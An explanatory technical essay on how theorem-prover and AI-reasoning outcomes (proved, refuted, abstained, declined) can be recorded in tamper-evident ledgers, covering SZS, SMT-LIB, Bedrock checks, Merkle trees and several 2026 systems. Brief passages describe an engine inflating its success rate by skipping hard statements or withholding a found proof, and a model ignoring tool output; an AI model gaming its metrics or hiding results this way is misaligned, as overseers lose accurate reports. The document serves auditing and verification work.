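A ledger that records only "proved" or "not proved" would use the second label for events that need different responses. If the kernel rejects a certificate, the statement may still be true, and the engine should try again. If the engine runs out of time, the operator can extend the budget or bring in another engine. If a checker declines the format, as two did with the Riemann proof in November, the operator should keep the certificate and look for a checker that can read it. An ambiguous question has to go back to the person who asked it. If the statement is *independent* of the axioms, meaning that they neither prove nor refute it, more searching cannot settle it until somebody adds an assumption.

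Software can get stuck when its designers don't allow for an undecided result. Libre-Chip's copy of the repository for Z3, a widely used solver, describes a parallel version that could finish only by proving a formula satisfiable or unsatisfiable. When it couldn't decide a formula about arrays, it rechecked the same case until it reached the time limit.

### Vocabularies that solvers already share

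*The SZS Ontologies for Automated Reasoning Software* (Sutcliffe, 2008) points out that theorem provers mostly run as components of larger systems. Other programs therefore have to interpret their results. SZS provides a common set of status words for this. A prover prints one status line, such as `% SZS status GaveUp for SYN075+1`, followed by any proof or counterexample.

TPTP's *SZS Ontology* defines the terms by the situations in which the axioms and the claim are true. For example, the axioms could be the known facts about Ann and a company rule that full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible for parental leave, and the claim could be that Ann is eligible.

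- If Ann is full-time with 18 months' service, she is eligible in every situation that fits the axioms. The status is Theorem.
- If the only known fact is that she is full-time, she is eligible in some situations and not in others. The status is NoConsequence, the SZS term for independence.
- If the axioms also contain a rule that excludes her, the claim is false in every situation that fits. The status is CounterTheorem.
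- If the facts conflict, no situation fits and anything follows. The status is ContradictoryAxioms.

A prover reports CounterSatisfiable when it has found just one situation in which the claim is false. This shows that the claim is not a theorem, but leaves open whether the axioms refute it. For example, if Ann has only six months' service, the first rule doesn't refute her claim, because it decides only the claims of people who meet its conditions.

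A second list of SZS terms covers runs without a result. Timeout means that a time limit ran out, GaveUp means that the prover stopped on its own, and Inappropriate means that it cannot process this type of problem. The list also includes InProgress and NotTried because, according to TPTP, a missing result is not a failure if the software is still running or has not started.

SMT-LIB is the standard language for SMT solvers, which extend SAT solving to arithmetic, arrays and other data. To test a claim, a user gives the solver the axioms and the *negation* of the claim. Under the current standard (SMT-LIB, 2026), the solver returns `unsat` if no situation satisfies them all, which means the claim follows from the axioms. It returns `sat` if it has found a situation that does, and `unknown` if the search was inconclusive. cvc5's *UnknownExplanation* divides `unknown` into separate codes for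 causes such as the time limit, the memory limit, an incomplete method and an unsupported feature. Other solvers give the reason as free text, which is harder for a program to act on. For example, in a log on Hackage, the Haskell package archive, one solver gave the reason that the state of the last check "is not known".

Under the standard, a solver may print a candidate situation after `unknown`, but that situation doesn't have to satisfy the formulas, so nobody should record it in the ledger as a counterexample. The standard also lets each solver use its own proof format. Users who trust the solvers can swap one for another because the replies are shared, but a checker has to support each solver's proofs.

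Amazon's Bedrock service applies similar ideas to chatbots. Its Automated Reasoning checks compare an answer with a company's rules, which the service has translated into logic. Several language models each translate the question and the answer, and an SMT solver tests the result. AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding* lists seven possible results, which line up fairly well with the older terms:

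| Situation | SZS | SMT-LIB reply | Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim follows | Theorem | `unsat` | VALID |
| Its negation follows | CounterTheorem | `sat` | INVALID |
| Neither follows | NoConsequence | `sat` | SATISFIABLE |
| The axioms conflict | ContradictoryAxioms | `unsat` | IMPOSSIBLE |
| The search was inconclusive | Timeout, GaveUp and others | `unknown` | TOO_COMPLEX |
| The text has several readings | None | None | TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS |
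| The text has nothing the rules cover | None | None | NO_TRANSLATIONS |

One SMT-LIB reply isn't enough to tell the first four rows apart. The user has to run the solver again on the claim itself instead of its negation, and the two replies together identify the row.

Bedrock needs the last two rows because it starts from ordinary language. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, VALID covers only the parts of the text that the models translated. In the page's example, a student claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the rules have no variable for fake notes, the result may be VALID, probably with "fake doctor's note" listed as untranslated. A ledger that recorded VALID without that list would mislead its readers.

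A status word is also only a claim until someone checks the evidence for it. A test report in the same copy of the Z3 repository, hosted by Libre-Chip, lists 15 files with wrong SZS results, including several theorems that the solver reported as CounterSatisfiable. The SZS system uses the term Assurance for a status that comes with no proof.

### Six outcomes for a ledger

Most ledgers could manage with six outcomes:

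| Outcome | Evidence | Can a kernel check it? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | Proof of the statement | Yes | Use the result |
| Refuted | Proof of the negation | Yes | Correct the statement or drop it |
| Independent | Proof that the axioms settle neither side | Yes, as a separate formal statement | Add an assumption or a missing fact |
| Abstained | The engine's report and its stated reason | No | Allow more time or change the engine |
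| Declined | A certificate that the checker could not process | Not this kernel | Find or write a checker for the format |
| Unclear | Competing translations of the question | No | Ask the person who posed it |

"Declined" is a kind of abstention, since no proof has been accepted yet, but it should have its own label because the certificate may be valid. A rejected certificate belongs under "abstained", with "rejected" as the reason. A kernel can repeat the rejection, but this only confirms that the certificate is invalid.

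In Ann's case, two situations that fit the axioms are enough to show independence, one in which she is eligible and one in which she is not. A program can check both by substitution, and Bedrock returns such a pair with every SATISFIABLE result. To show that a statement is independent of the axioms of mathematics, somebody has to formalize the axioms themselves and prove the independence in a system that may need stronger assumptions. Conflicting axioms need no seventh label, because they allow accepted proofs of both a statement and its negation, and a ledger that holds both should raise an alarm.

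### What can be verified about an abstention

An accepted proof can persuade someone who distrusts the engine, but an abstention is only the engine's report that it found nothing. The engine may have searched for a week, stopped after a second, or found a proof and withheld it. A kernel cannot distinguish these cases because an abstention comes with no certificate to check.

An outsider can verify some facts about the attempt, starting with its budget. A limit measured in solver steps is better evidence than one measured in seconds, because a fast machine gets further in a second than a slow one. The standard has an option for such a limit, but the solver in the Hackage log returned "unsupported" when queried about it. Language model runs are even harder to reproduce because their output is partly random. Koomullil (2026) calculates in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* that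 two runs differ seven times in eight if the output is as unpredictable as a fair choice among eight options.

The operator can also commit to an attempt before the run by publishing a digest of the statement, engine version, settings and time limit, and marking the entry "in progress". Afterwards, the operator publishes a digest of the full transcript. An auditor who receives the transcript can confirm that nobody has edited it since, and an entry still marked "in progress" months later shows that a run is unaccounted for. The commitment can't show that the engine searched thoroughly, or that the operator didn't run it privately first and announce only the promising attempts.

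If one engine leaves a statement undecided, somebody can give it to another. If the second engine finds a proof, the kernel can check it, and the ledger records the new result alongside the earlier abstention. The proof doesn't show that the first engine withheld anything, since that engine may have been weaker. If the second engine also fails, the statement is probably hard for both, but that is little evidence of whether it is true.

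### Coverage, error and engines that hold back

Two numbers describe a system that may abstain. If it receives N questions and answers A of them, W wrongly, then

- *coverage* = A / N
- *error among accepted answers* = W / A

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the study of this trade-off to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should refuse to answer. Withholding more answers lowers the error if the system's confidence ranks its answers well. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) states this condition explicitly.

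Coverage and error have to be reported together, as an example in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows. Two models are each given 10,000 questions. The first answers 500 and gets 5 wrong, so its coverage is 5% and its error 1%. The second answers 8,000 and gets 800 wrong, so its coverage is 80% and its error 10%. The second gives 7,200 correct answers and the first only 495, even though the first looks safer. If the second model answered only the 500 questions it was surest of, it might also get just 5 wrong. Its error would then fall from 10% to 1%, but it would withhold 6,705 correct answers.

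When a trusted kernel checks every proof, almost no accepted proof should be wrong, at least relative to its formal statement. An engine can still inflate its success rate by skipping hard statements. Suppose an engine tries 100 statements and proves 60. If it had tried only the 60 easiest and proved 54, its success rate would have risen from 60% to 90% even though it proved six fewer. The operator can prevent this by dividing the number proved by the number of statements posed, including those the engine skipped.

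Training can make an engine withhold answers even if nobody intends to make its figures look better. Zhang and colleagues studied models trained to abstain on factual questions, where one typical scheme gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The coverage of such models, or the share of questions they answer, tends to settle in a narrow, cautious range. One method's coverage barely changed even after retraining with different rewards for abstaining. The researchers got better results by training the model only to answer correctly and letting a separate program decide which answers to withhold. At equal coverage, this approach had an average error 1.5 percentage points lower than that of the best abstention-trained rival, though it did better in only 17 of the 27 comparisons.

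Their experiments did not involve proofs, but the division should suit a proof-checked interface even better. The kernel already rejects bad proofs, and each rejection wastes only the time spent checking, so an operator has little reason to penalize an engine for submitting a proof that might fail.

### Keeping part of an answer

An answer with ten claims may contain only one bad claim. Koomullil calls abstaining on the whole answer an overcorrection and proposes releasing the *maximal certifiable residue*, the most valuable set of claims that satisfies every stated constraint. The system logs the claims it drops.

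A language model first splits the answer into claims. Another model scores how strongly the retrieved documents support or contradict each one. Fixed thresholds turn the scores into one of four statuses: supported, contradicted, contested (both scores are high) or unknown (neither is). Koomullil's worked example is a piece of clinical advice:

| Claim | Weight | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
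| Diagnosis | 3.0 | Supported | Kept |
| Recommended drug | 2.0 | Supported | Dropped |
| Dose frequency | 1.0 | Supported | Kept |
| Allergy check finds the drug safe | 1.5 | Contradicted | Dropped |
| Follow-up schedule | 0.5 | Unknown | Dropped |

The drug has good support, but a separate constraint forbids ordering it unless the allergy check is also supported. The system keeps claims with a total weight of 4.0 out of 8.0. Missing constraints can lead to results that don't make sense. Here, the system keeps the dose frequency without the drug it belongs to, because no constraint links the two.

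Lean checks that the remaining claims satisfy the constraints and that no permitted set weighs more. The second check can be hard because each extra claim doubles the number of possible sets. A mistake in this check would make the answer less complete but would not let a forbidden claim through. Lean does not check the scores. Koomullil lists the language models' judgements as named assumptions, so the certificate doesn't show that the diagnosis is right, or even that the documents support it.

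Koomullil tested the contradiction check on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each involve several documents. The check caught every planted contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. A simpler similarity check had to block at least 26.6% of sound answers to catch every contradiction. These figures come from a fifth version of the test, after he had rewritten some of the hypotheses. They cover the statuses, not the choice of which claims to keep.

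The idea also applies to proofs, with a stronger guarantee. If an engine proves nine of a theorem's ten lemmas, the ledger can record nine proved statements and one abstention. The theorem stays unproved, but the next engine can start from the nine proved lemmas.

### Questions with no formal statement

Most everyday questions would never reach a kernel, because nobody has written them as formal statements. An interface that abstained on all of them would make few errors but be of little use. With Bedrock, though, a company that formalizes its leave policy once can check thousands of ordinary questions against it. The check then depends on language models translating each question correctly. AWS lets customers set how many of the models must agree, and warns that a stricter setting gives fewer definite results while a looser one risks wrong ones.

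Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, use no formal statements. In their system, one language model answers the question and another rewrites the answer as a series of states, each listing what is known so far. Each step from one state to the next must rest on a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Other language models then judge each step separately. For example, a computation can turn 2x + 3 = 7 into x = 2, but it can divide by a quantity only if an earlier step has shown that the quantity is nonzero. If the judges reject a step and a limited number of repair attempts fail, the system withholds the answer.

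Theoria was tested on 185 expert-level questions. The answering model alone, which could search the web, got 155 right, an error rate of 16.2% at full coverage. Theoria certified 105 answers, of which 96 matched the official ones, an error rate of 8.6% at 56.8% coverage. On the 80 questions it withheld, the answering model had been right 58 times and wrong 22 times. Withholding 80 at random would have removed about 13 wrong answers, so the judges did better than chance, but they withheld between two and three correct answers for each wrong one.

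Checking step by step did not lower the error rate, however. Two language models gave each whole answer a confidence score, and 97 and 98 of the 105 answers they scored highest were correct. Step-by-step checking helped more against planted mistakes. In 95 arguments with one planted mistake each, Theoria's judges caught 90, while a model reading the whole argument caught 79. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, where they caught 29 and 20 out of 32. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors.

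Saldivar and Slivinski also report that all 105 certified answers were correct or at least defensible. That figure relies on language models as referees. A panel of four models reviewed the nine disputed answers and clearly favoured Theoria on two and the official answer on one, but found the other six ambiguous. The safer figure is nine mismatches with the official answers in 105, and with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%. No one has tested the system against an engine trained to fool its judges.

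An operator can reasonably use both kernel checking and model judging, but should label their results differently. Theoria's results could be labelled "judged acceptable", and each entry should name the judging models and keep the full list of steps. A reader can rerun a kernel on an old certificate years later, but the models that judged an informal argument may no longer be available.

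## Building a ledger that shows tampering

A recorded outcome is useful to an outsider only if the operator can't secretly change it later. The basic tool is the *hash*, which earlier sections called a digest. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and nobody knows how to find two files with the same hash.

### What goes into an entry

| Field | Content | What goes wrong without it |
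|---|---|---|
| Statement hash | Hash of the formal statement and every definition behind it | Readers can't tell exactly which claim the entry is about |
| Outcome | Proved, refuted, abstained and so on, with any reason | A timeout looks like a refutation |
| Certificate hash | Hash of the proof or counterexample | The operator could swap in a different file |
| Versions | Exact versions of the kernel, other checkers and libraries | Nobody can repeat the check |
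| Axioms | The list from the axiom audit | A proof that relies on `native_decide` looks like any other |
| Engine identifier | The engine's name, version and settings | An auditor can't trace a run of bad results to one engine |
| Budget and time | The limit, the amount used and the date | Giving up after a second looks like giving up after a week |
| Earlier entry | The number of any entry that this one updates or corrects | Readers may rely on an outdated result |

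The statement hash needs the most care. A hash of the name `RiemannHypothesis` alone would stay the same if somebody changed the definition behind it, so the operator should hash the exported statement together with the definitions it uses.

Two statements with the same meaning can also have different hashes, for example if they use different variable names. To avoid this, the operator first puts each statement into a *canonical* form, one agreed way of writing it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trace-Tree Magmas*, had to do this when they combined two collections of algebraic equations. Removing the overlap left 4,188 records. Merging equations that differed only in their variable names or in which side came first left 4,187. They chose not to merge mirror-image equations, although a solution for one converts easily into a solution for the other. Either choice is reasonable, but an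 operator has to publish the rule so that outsiders can compute the same hash. The whole entry needs a fixed format too, because two programs may write the same fields in a different order.

The entry should include the engine identifier, but the statement hash must not. If the statement hash included the engine's name, a statement that engine A abstained on and engine B later proved would have two unrelated hashes, and a reader who looked up the abstention would not find the proof. The ledger's software would also miss contradictions, because it could not match a statement proved by one engine with its negation proved by another. A separate *entry hash* covers all the fields, including the engine, so any later change to the engine's name can be detected.

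### Chains and trees

The operator adds entries in batches. For each batch the operator computes one hash, R_t, that depends on every entry in it, and then a new *head* for the whole ledger:

L_t = Hash(L_(t−1) || R_t)

The sign || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The formula comes from *MathLedger* (Abdullah, 2026), which describes a prototype ledger for AI reasoning. If someone alters an entry in batch 3, R_3 changes, which changes L_3 and every later head. Anyone who saved one of those heads can detect the alteration.

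R_t is the root of a *Merkle tree*. Take a batch of four entries, a, b, c and d. The operator hashes each one to get h_a, h_b, h_c and h_d, then hashes them in pairs:

- h_ab = Hash(h_a || h_b)
- h_cd = Hash(h_c || h_d)
- R = Hash(h_ab || h_cd)

To show that c is in the batch, the operator gives the reader c and two hashes, h_d and h_ab. The reader hashes c, combines the result with h_d to get h_cd, combines that with h_ab and compares the answer with R. This *inclusion proof* works without showing the reader the other three entries, which matters if some are confidential.

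Doubling the number of entries in the tree adds one hash to an inclusion proof. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, a proof for a tree of one million entries needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

A *consistency proof* shows that a newer ledger still contains an older one unchanged. If the tree above grows from four entries to eight, its new root is Hash(R || h_efgh), where h_efgh covers the four new entries. A reader who saved R needs only h_efgh to confirm that the new root contains the old tree. Some other sizes require a few more hashes.

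Consistency proofs are longer with a chain of separate batches. A reader who saved L_5 and now sees L_8 needs R_6, R_7 and R_8. With a million entries in 1,000 batches of 1,000, an inclusion proof within a batch takes only 10 hashes, but connecting the oldest batch to the latest head takes the roots of the 999 later batches, about 32 KB. A single growing tree avoids this. The difference is small compared with a certificate like the Riemann Hypothesis export, but it could matter on a phone or in a program that checks thousands of entries.

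Small mistakes in the design can leave part of an entry unprotected. Abdullah computes R_t over a sorted list of proof identifiers. If an identifier doesn't depend on the recorded verdict, someone could change the verdict without changing R_t. The safest choice is to compute R_t over hashes of the complete entries.

### False entries, missing entries and split views

An operator can write "proved" beside a statement that no kernel has checked, and the hashes then preserve the false entry just as they would a true one. Readers can catch this by running a kernel on the certificate, but only if somebody has kept the certificate, because the ledger stores only its hash.

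An operator can also keep two ledgers, each with a valid chain, and show them to different readers. The readers will notice only if they compare heads, so the usual defence against such a *split view* is to have outside *witnesses* sign the heads. Each witness keeps the last head it signed and signs a new one only after receiving a consistency proof between the two. Readers accept a head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

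With five witnesses and a rule that three must sign, two conflicting heads need six signatures, so at least one witness has to sign both. A single dishonest witness could be enough for the fraud. If four must sign, the two heads need eight signatures, and at least three witnesses have to sign both. But under the stricter rule, the ledger can't publish a new head while two witnesses are offline. The dozens of people who built the same export of the Riemann proof in November were informal witnesses, though nobody had asked them to compare later versions.

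The best-known system of this type records the certificates that browsers use to identify websites, which are unrelated to proof certificates. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs in which anyone can look for certificates that an authority should not have issued. Browsers are meant to refuse certificates that aren't in a log, which would force authorities to log every certificate they issue. RFC 9162 replaced an earlier specification, RFC 6962, but has the status "experimental".

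A log can also issue a signed timestamp as a promise to add an entry. According to a draft of the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone who has seen the timestamp can later request an inclusion proof, and the log's failure to supply one is evidence that it has operated incorrectly. A theorem ledger could issue similar receipts for submitted statements, so that if the operator dropped a statement, its submitter could prove it.

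The IETF, which writes technical standards for the internet, has been extending this approach to other kinds of record through its SCITT working group. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2024) observed that such logs had worked for digital certificates but that nobody had a general design for wider use. The architecture it proposed became RFC 9943, a proposed standard, in June 2026, according to IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. In July the group submitted a format for one type of log receipt for approval, and in late August its specification for how programs communicate with such a log was with the RFC Editor for final editing. A theorem ledger could probably use these standards for its signatures and receipts, but somebody would still have to define the fields for statements,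 axioms and outcomes.

### What TrustBound proved about missing records

A customer who refuses any theorem without a ledger entry gives the operator a reason to record every success. Nobody relies on a failed search, so customers give the operator no similar reason to record abstentions, and an operator who wants to hide failures can leave them out.

*TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem with payments. A travel company's AI agent requests a $200 hotel payment, and no reply arrives. Stopping the agent doesn't cancel the request, which may still be waiting at the payment provider. The company can't close its accounts until it knows whether more payments can happen and which ones already have.

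The solution has three rules. The payment service writes each payment in a journal before giving it authority to proceed. The service later puts up a *fence*, after which it accepts no new entries and grants no new authority. It then waits until each payment has either finished or permanently lost its authority, and collects the true outcomes.

Nandi and colleagues proved in Lean that, after the fence, the journal contains every payment that has happened or still could. A payment can get authority only if it is in the journal, making the payment uses up that authority, and cancelling it creates no new payment, so no permitted step can lead to a payment outside the journal. Once no authority remains, the list of completed payments can't change, and truthful reports on the journal's entries give a complete account. They also removed eight of the proof's premises one at a time, and Lean rejected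 each altered proof.

The theorem assumes that every payment goes through the service, and it doesn't give an auditor a way to detect missing records. Nandi and colleagues show that records alone can't establish this assumption. In one simulation, they compared two runs in which the service received the same data. Payments totaled 200 cents in one run and 300 in the other, because an extra payment had bypassed the service. An auditor who sees only the service's records has to reach the same verdict on both runs.

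The rules would carry over to a theorem ledger if the engine received computing time only after the statement had an entry. At the end of a month, the operator could stop accepting statements and wait for the remaining runs to finish. If the ledger listed 100 statements, and the engine had proved 60, refuted 5 and abstained on 33, two runs would still be open and the operator could not close the month. Requiring an entry first improves on the voluntary announcements described in the previous section because an unannounced run would get no computing time. The requirement fails if the operator can run the engine on another computer, so outsiders have to trust whoever controls the hardware.

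The evidence for the payment software is weaker than the theorem. Nandi and colleagues used a simulated provider and had Lean check only six recorded histories of the service against the model. Their tests also exposed a bug that could affect any ledger with several programs reporting to it. One program read a payment's status and paused, while another recorded the final result. When the first program resumed, it submitted its old reading. Both reports had been true when the programs read them, but the service recorded a conflict that permanently blocked the accounts from closing. The researchers fixed this by making each reading and its journal update a single operation.

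### MathLedger's record of successes and failures

MathLedger closely resembles the ledger described so far, but it is also meant to train the engine. A verifier examines each piece of the engine's reasoning and returns 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure or ⊥ for an abstention. Items that pass go into the ledger, which Abdullah calls *monotone* because the set of accepted items can only grow. The outcomes also adjust the engine, making behaviour that leads to failures or abstentions less likely.

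At each step, called an epoch, MathLedger computes two Merkle roots. One, r_t, covers the reasoning. The other, u_t, covers the user's side, including what the page displayed and what the user confirmed. A further hash ties them together:

H_t = Hash("EPOCH:" || r_t || u_t)

Both roots are 32 bytes long, so the joined data can be split back into its parts in only one way. The label at the front distinguishes this hash from others in the system. Once H_t is public, the operator can't pair the same reasoning with a different user action. Abdullah calls this *dual attestation*. The formula contains no signature, though, so it shows that the two records belong together but not who produced either of them.

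Rejected reasoning, abstentions and engine changes that the system's rules blocked go into a separate record, so that nobody mistakes them for accepted knowledge. Each item has a label, and the record includes a hash of the rules file. A checking program stops with an error if a label is missing or the rules file doesn't match its hash. An auditor can therefore confirm which rule blocked a particular change. Abdullah says the design assumes an operator who is honest but may make mistakes, and that it does not protect against a malicious verifier.

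The published experiments used a synthetic program in place of the verifier, so they involved no real proof checking, and connecting Lean was left to a later phase. The system ran in "shadow mode", recording verdicts but blocking nothing. Abdullah does not claim that the engine became more capable or that its training stabilized, and every run failed the test for excessive variation. The bookkeeping did work, as an audit of 100 blocks found all the hashes in order and two alarms went off when they should have. The prototype shows that such a record can be built, but gives no evidence that training on it produces a better engine.

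The training goal also conflicts with the paper's description of it. Abdullah writes that the system is rewarded for knowing what it doesn't know, but training is meant to reduce epistemic risk, defined as the probability of any outcome other than a pass. An engine that abstains on 30 questions out of 100 therefore has the same risk as one that gets those 30 wrong.

### When a better engine arrives

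The public demo of MathLedger can check only simple arithmetic. It marks 2 + 2 = 4 as verified and 2 + 2 = 5 as refuted, and it abstains on the claim that √2 is irrational. Its documentation says that an abstention is final, even if someone later adds a better verifier, because a record that changed its past outcomes would be useless as evidence.

Applied to statements, this rule would defeat the purpose of a replaceable engine. A system with Lean attached could immediately prove that √2 is irrational, for example, but an earlier outcome for that claim would still stand. MathLedger's proposed solution is to resubmit the claim in a later epoch, where it would get a new identifier. But according to the documentation, the demo computes the identifier from the subject area, claim, checking method and format version, not the epoch. As written, the same claim checked by the same method would get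 its old identifier and the outcome already recorded, which nobody may change.

Separate hashes for statements and entries remove the conflict:

| Entry | Statement | Engine | Outcome | Earlier entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | √2 is irrational | A | Abstained after 10 minutes | None |
| 977 | √2 is irrational | B | Proved | 412 |

Both rows have the same statement hash, so a search for the statement finds both. Entry 412 never has to change, because it remains true that engine A found nothing in ten minutes. The operator can display "proved" as the statement's current status, and an auditor can still count the abstention against engine A.

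The same method handles mistakes. If an operator records the wrong library version, or a kernel accepts a false proof as Lean's did for the Collatz conjecture in July, a new entry can point to the old one and explain the error. In Abdullah's MathLedger, accepted statements can never be withdrawn, which is safe only if the verifier never makes a mistake. A ledger should instead keep every entry permanently but allow the list of currently accepted results to shrink.

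An operator could show someone a withdrawn theorem with a valid inclusion proof, because a proof that entry 412 is in the ledger doesn't show whether entry 977 later withdrew it. One defence is a second Merkle tree that lists each statement hash once, in order, with the number of its latest entry. The operator includes the root of this index in each new head. For a million statements, proving which entry is the latest would take about 20 more hashes. People who download the whole ledger can rebuild the index and report any mistake in it.

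### Blockchains and voting

Some projects replace the single operator with a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together under shared rules. Qeditas and a later project, Proofgold, did this for formal mathematics. Computers in such a network run a proof checker before they accept a block containing a theorem, and people can offer a bounty for the proof of an open statement. How someone found a proof doesn't affect whether the network accepts it, so the engine is easy to change. The kernel is much harder to change because the checker is part of the shared rules and everyone has to switch together. Bounties reward only successes, so abstentions would normally go unrecorded. Few volunteers would want to store and check a proof the size of the Riemann export.

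*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a blockchain to audit informal reasoning, which no kernel can check. The system splits a language model's argument into segments and sends them to auditors, which can be programs, other language models or people. The auditors vote on whether each segment is correct. Each auditor first submits a hash of the vote and reveals the vote only after everyone has committed, so that auditors can't copy one another. The blockchain then records the outcome permanently.

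In a test on 200 arguments, the system's verdicts were right 72.4% of the time, compared with 68.7% for simple majority voting among models. More than a quarter of the verdicts on the blockchain would therefore have been wrong even without any dishonesty. When 20% of the votes were flipped to imitate dishonest auditors, the figures fell to 63.4% and 61.4%. In another test, on arguments written by two of the models, the voting system was right only 34.1% of the time, while one of those models judging alone was right 60.9% of the time. That model had a strong bias towards its own arguments, which the voting system is meant to remove, but the loss of accuracy is a serious drawback.

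The payments could also reward laziness. In Huang and colleagues' example, a correct vote earns 6 units, and an incorrect one leads to a fine of 8 at most half the time. An honest human auditor who is wrong on 30% of segments earns on average at least

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 8 × 0.5 = 3.0

per segment. They estimate that 70% to 85% of segments are correct. If the figure is 80%, an auditor who approves everything without reading it earns

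0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 8 × 0.5 = 4.0

or more. Huang and colleagues recognise the problem and expect such auditors to lose money eventually as their reputations fall. But reputation in their system follows the share of correct votes, which is 80% for the lazy auditor and 70% for the honest one. Their other remedy, planting segments with known errors, is more promising, and resembles the invalid proofs that the Lean Kernel Arena uses to test checkers.

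Auditors don't need to vote on a formal statement, because a sound kernel can check its certificate. If the kernel rejects the certificate, it is invalid even if a thousand auditors approve it.

### A receipt is not a proof

*Trace-Tree Magmas* separates writing proofs from checking them more carefully than most projects do. Zhao and colleagues searched for infinite structures that satisfy one equation but not another. Their program wrote a Lean proof for each structure it found, and a separate service called Judge checked the proofs. For each proof, Judge returned a receipt that identified the versions of Judge, Lean and Mathlib. The researchers counted a result only if it had a matching receipt marked "accepted".

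However, they say that a theorem's authority comes from the kernel's check, not from the receipt or its hash. A correct hash would not make a forged receipt genuine. Someone who has the Lean file can check the proof again even if they lose the receipt.

Their public archive lets readers repeat the work at three levels. A quick offline program checks that the files match their hashes and that each certificate has its receipt. Replaying the proofs in Lean takes longer but shows that the theorems hold. Repeating the search tests the engine. Of the archive's 731 receipt records, 728 are acceptances. Judge returned no result within an hour for the other three, and the researchers did not count those files as accepted, although alternative proofs of the same results passed.

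A later run of the same search missed twelve of the 643 problems that an early run had solved. Zhao and colleagues left the twelve out of their main count but kept the accepted certificates in the archive, where anyone can still check them.

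## Attesting the data and the checking run

A kernel checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but not where the premises came from. If a proof assumes that a table lists 17 executions in Córdoba, the kernel treats that number the same way whether somebody read it in the table or invented it. Similarly, an operator can write "accepted" next to a statement in the ledger without running any kernel. Attestation can help with both problems, but evidence for a premise has to come from its source, and evidence for a check from the machine that ran it.

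### Premises that come from a tool

A language model with a lookup tool may still ignore what the tool returns. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, changed Egypt's population to 12 in a table of country populations and left Yemen's at about 25 million. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked up both figures and then answered that Egypt had the larger population. It gave this answer in all three runs, and in three more when the question began "According to the table below".

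Ren designed a system called EG-VAR to prevent such answers. It has four layers:

1. Tools run fixed queries on a source, such as looking up a cell or adding up a column, and record each result with the query that produced it.
2. Rules written for that source turn stored values into claims about the world.
3. Lean's kernel checks the proof.
4. A language model, the engine, chooses the queries and writes the proof.

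Tool results and rules enter the Lean file as axioms. The engine can't add axioms, because an ordinary Python program assembles the file and the engine fills in only the body of the proof. An answer gets the label VERIFIED only if the kernel accepts a proof that starts from recorded tool results. Otherwise the system abstains. EG-VAR also has three lower grades of evidence: supported, plausible and speculative. Evidence can move down a grade but never up, so a conclusion that depends on a guess can't become "verified".

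The word "attested" overstates what an outsider can verify, because the attestation is a line that the Python program writes into the Lean file, not a signature from the source. Somebody who replays the file can confirm the reasoning and list the axioms, but they need the table and have to repeat the query to confirm that the tool returned 17. Ren counts the Python program as trusted and suggests that it could run inside protected hardware. A source could also sign its table, or publish a Merkle root so that readers could check single rows. A signature would still only identify who published a number, and the number could be wrong.

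### One query about the Spanish Inquisition

One of Ren's examples uses a table of the Inquisition's regional tribunals. The question is how many more executions Córdoba had than Valencia, counting both those in person and those "in effigie", when the Inquisition used an effigy because it did not have the person.

| Tribunal | Executed in person | Executed in effigy | Penanced |
|---|---|---|---|
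| Córdoba | 17 | 19 | 125 |
| Valencia | 2 | 0 | 49 |

The formal statement requires an answer and four totals, with verified evidence for each total. The answer must equal the sum of Córdoba's two totals minus the sum of Valencia's two.

The engine requests four sums from the tool and receives 17, 19, 2 and 0. The Python program writes these into the Lean file as facts about the table. A rule turns each one into a claim about a tribunal, for example that Córdoba's executions in person total 17. The engine proposes 34 and attaches the four pieces of evidence. Lean checks that each has the right column, tribunal and value, and that (17 + 19) − (2 + 0) = 34. The system takes the published answer directly from the accepted proof, so the engine can't prove 34 and then report a different number. No axiom would have supported a different total that the engine had learned from a history book.

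The arithmetic step uses `native_decide`, so it relies on compiled evaluation and adds an axiom. Ren also provides a replay program that audits the axioms and is supposed to allow only Lean's three standard ones, besides tool results, rules and the system's own library. If so, it should reject this example, yet Ren reports that all 120 proofs in the main test passed the audit. The kernel can compute such a small sum without compiled code, so the problem should be easy to fix.

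A wrong rule would do more damage. Suppose a rule mistakenly turned totals from the "Penanced" column into claims about executions in person. The kernel would certify (125 + 19) − (49 + 0) = 95, and the answer would carry the same VERIFIED label. Ren says that a wrong rule can certify a wrong claim.

Someone therefore has to read the rules, and there can be many of them; the table of country populations has 63. Ren calls the rules audited, but language models did most of the auditing. Claude Sonnet drafted the rules, GPT-5.4 reviewed them, and Lean checked that they were well formed. Ren looked at acceptance rates and recurring faults across whole batches, and did not edit any individual entry.

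### What the experiments compared

The main test used 120 questions from TableBench, a collection of questions about tables, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the engine. The last row of the table below comes from a separate test on the same questions.

| Setup | Answers matching the reference |
|---|---|
| Table in the prompt, no tools | 107 (89.2%) |
| All tools | 113 (94.2%) |
| Tools chosen for each table | 114 (95.0%) |
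| EG-VAR, correct formal statement supplied | 120 (100%) |
| EG-VAR, formal statement written by the model | 101 (84.2%) |

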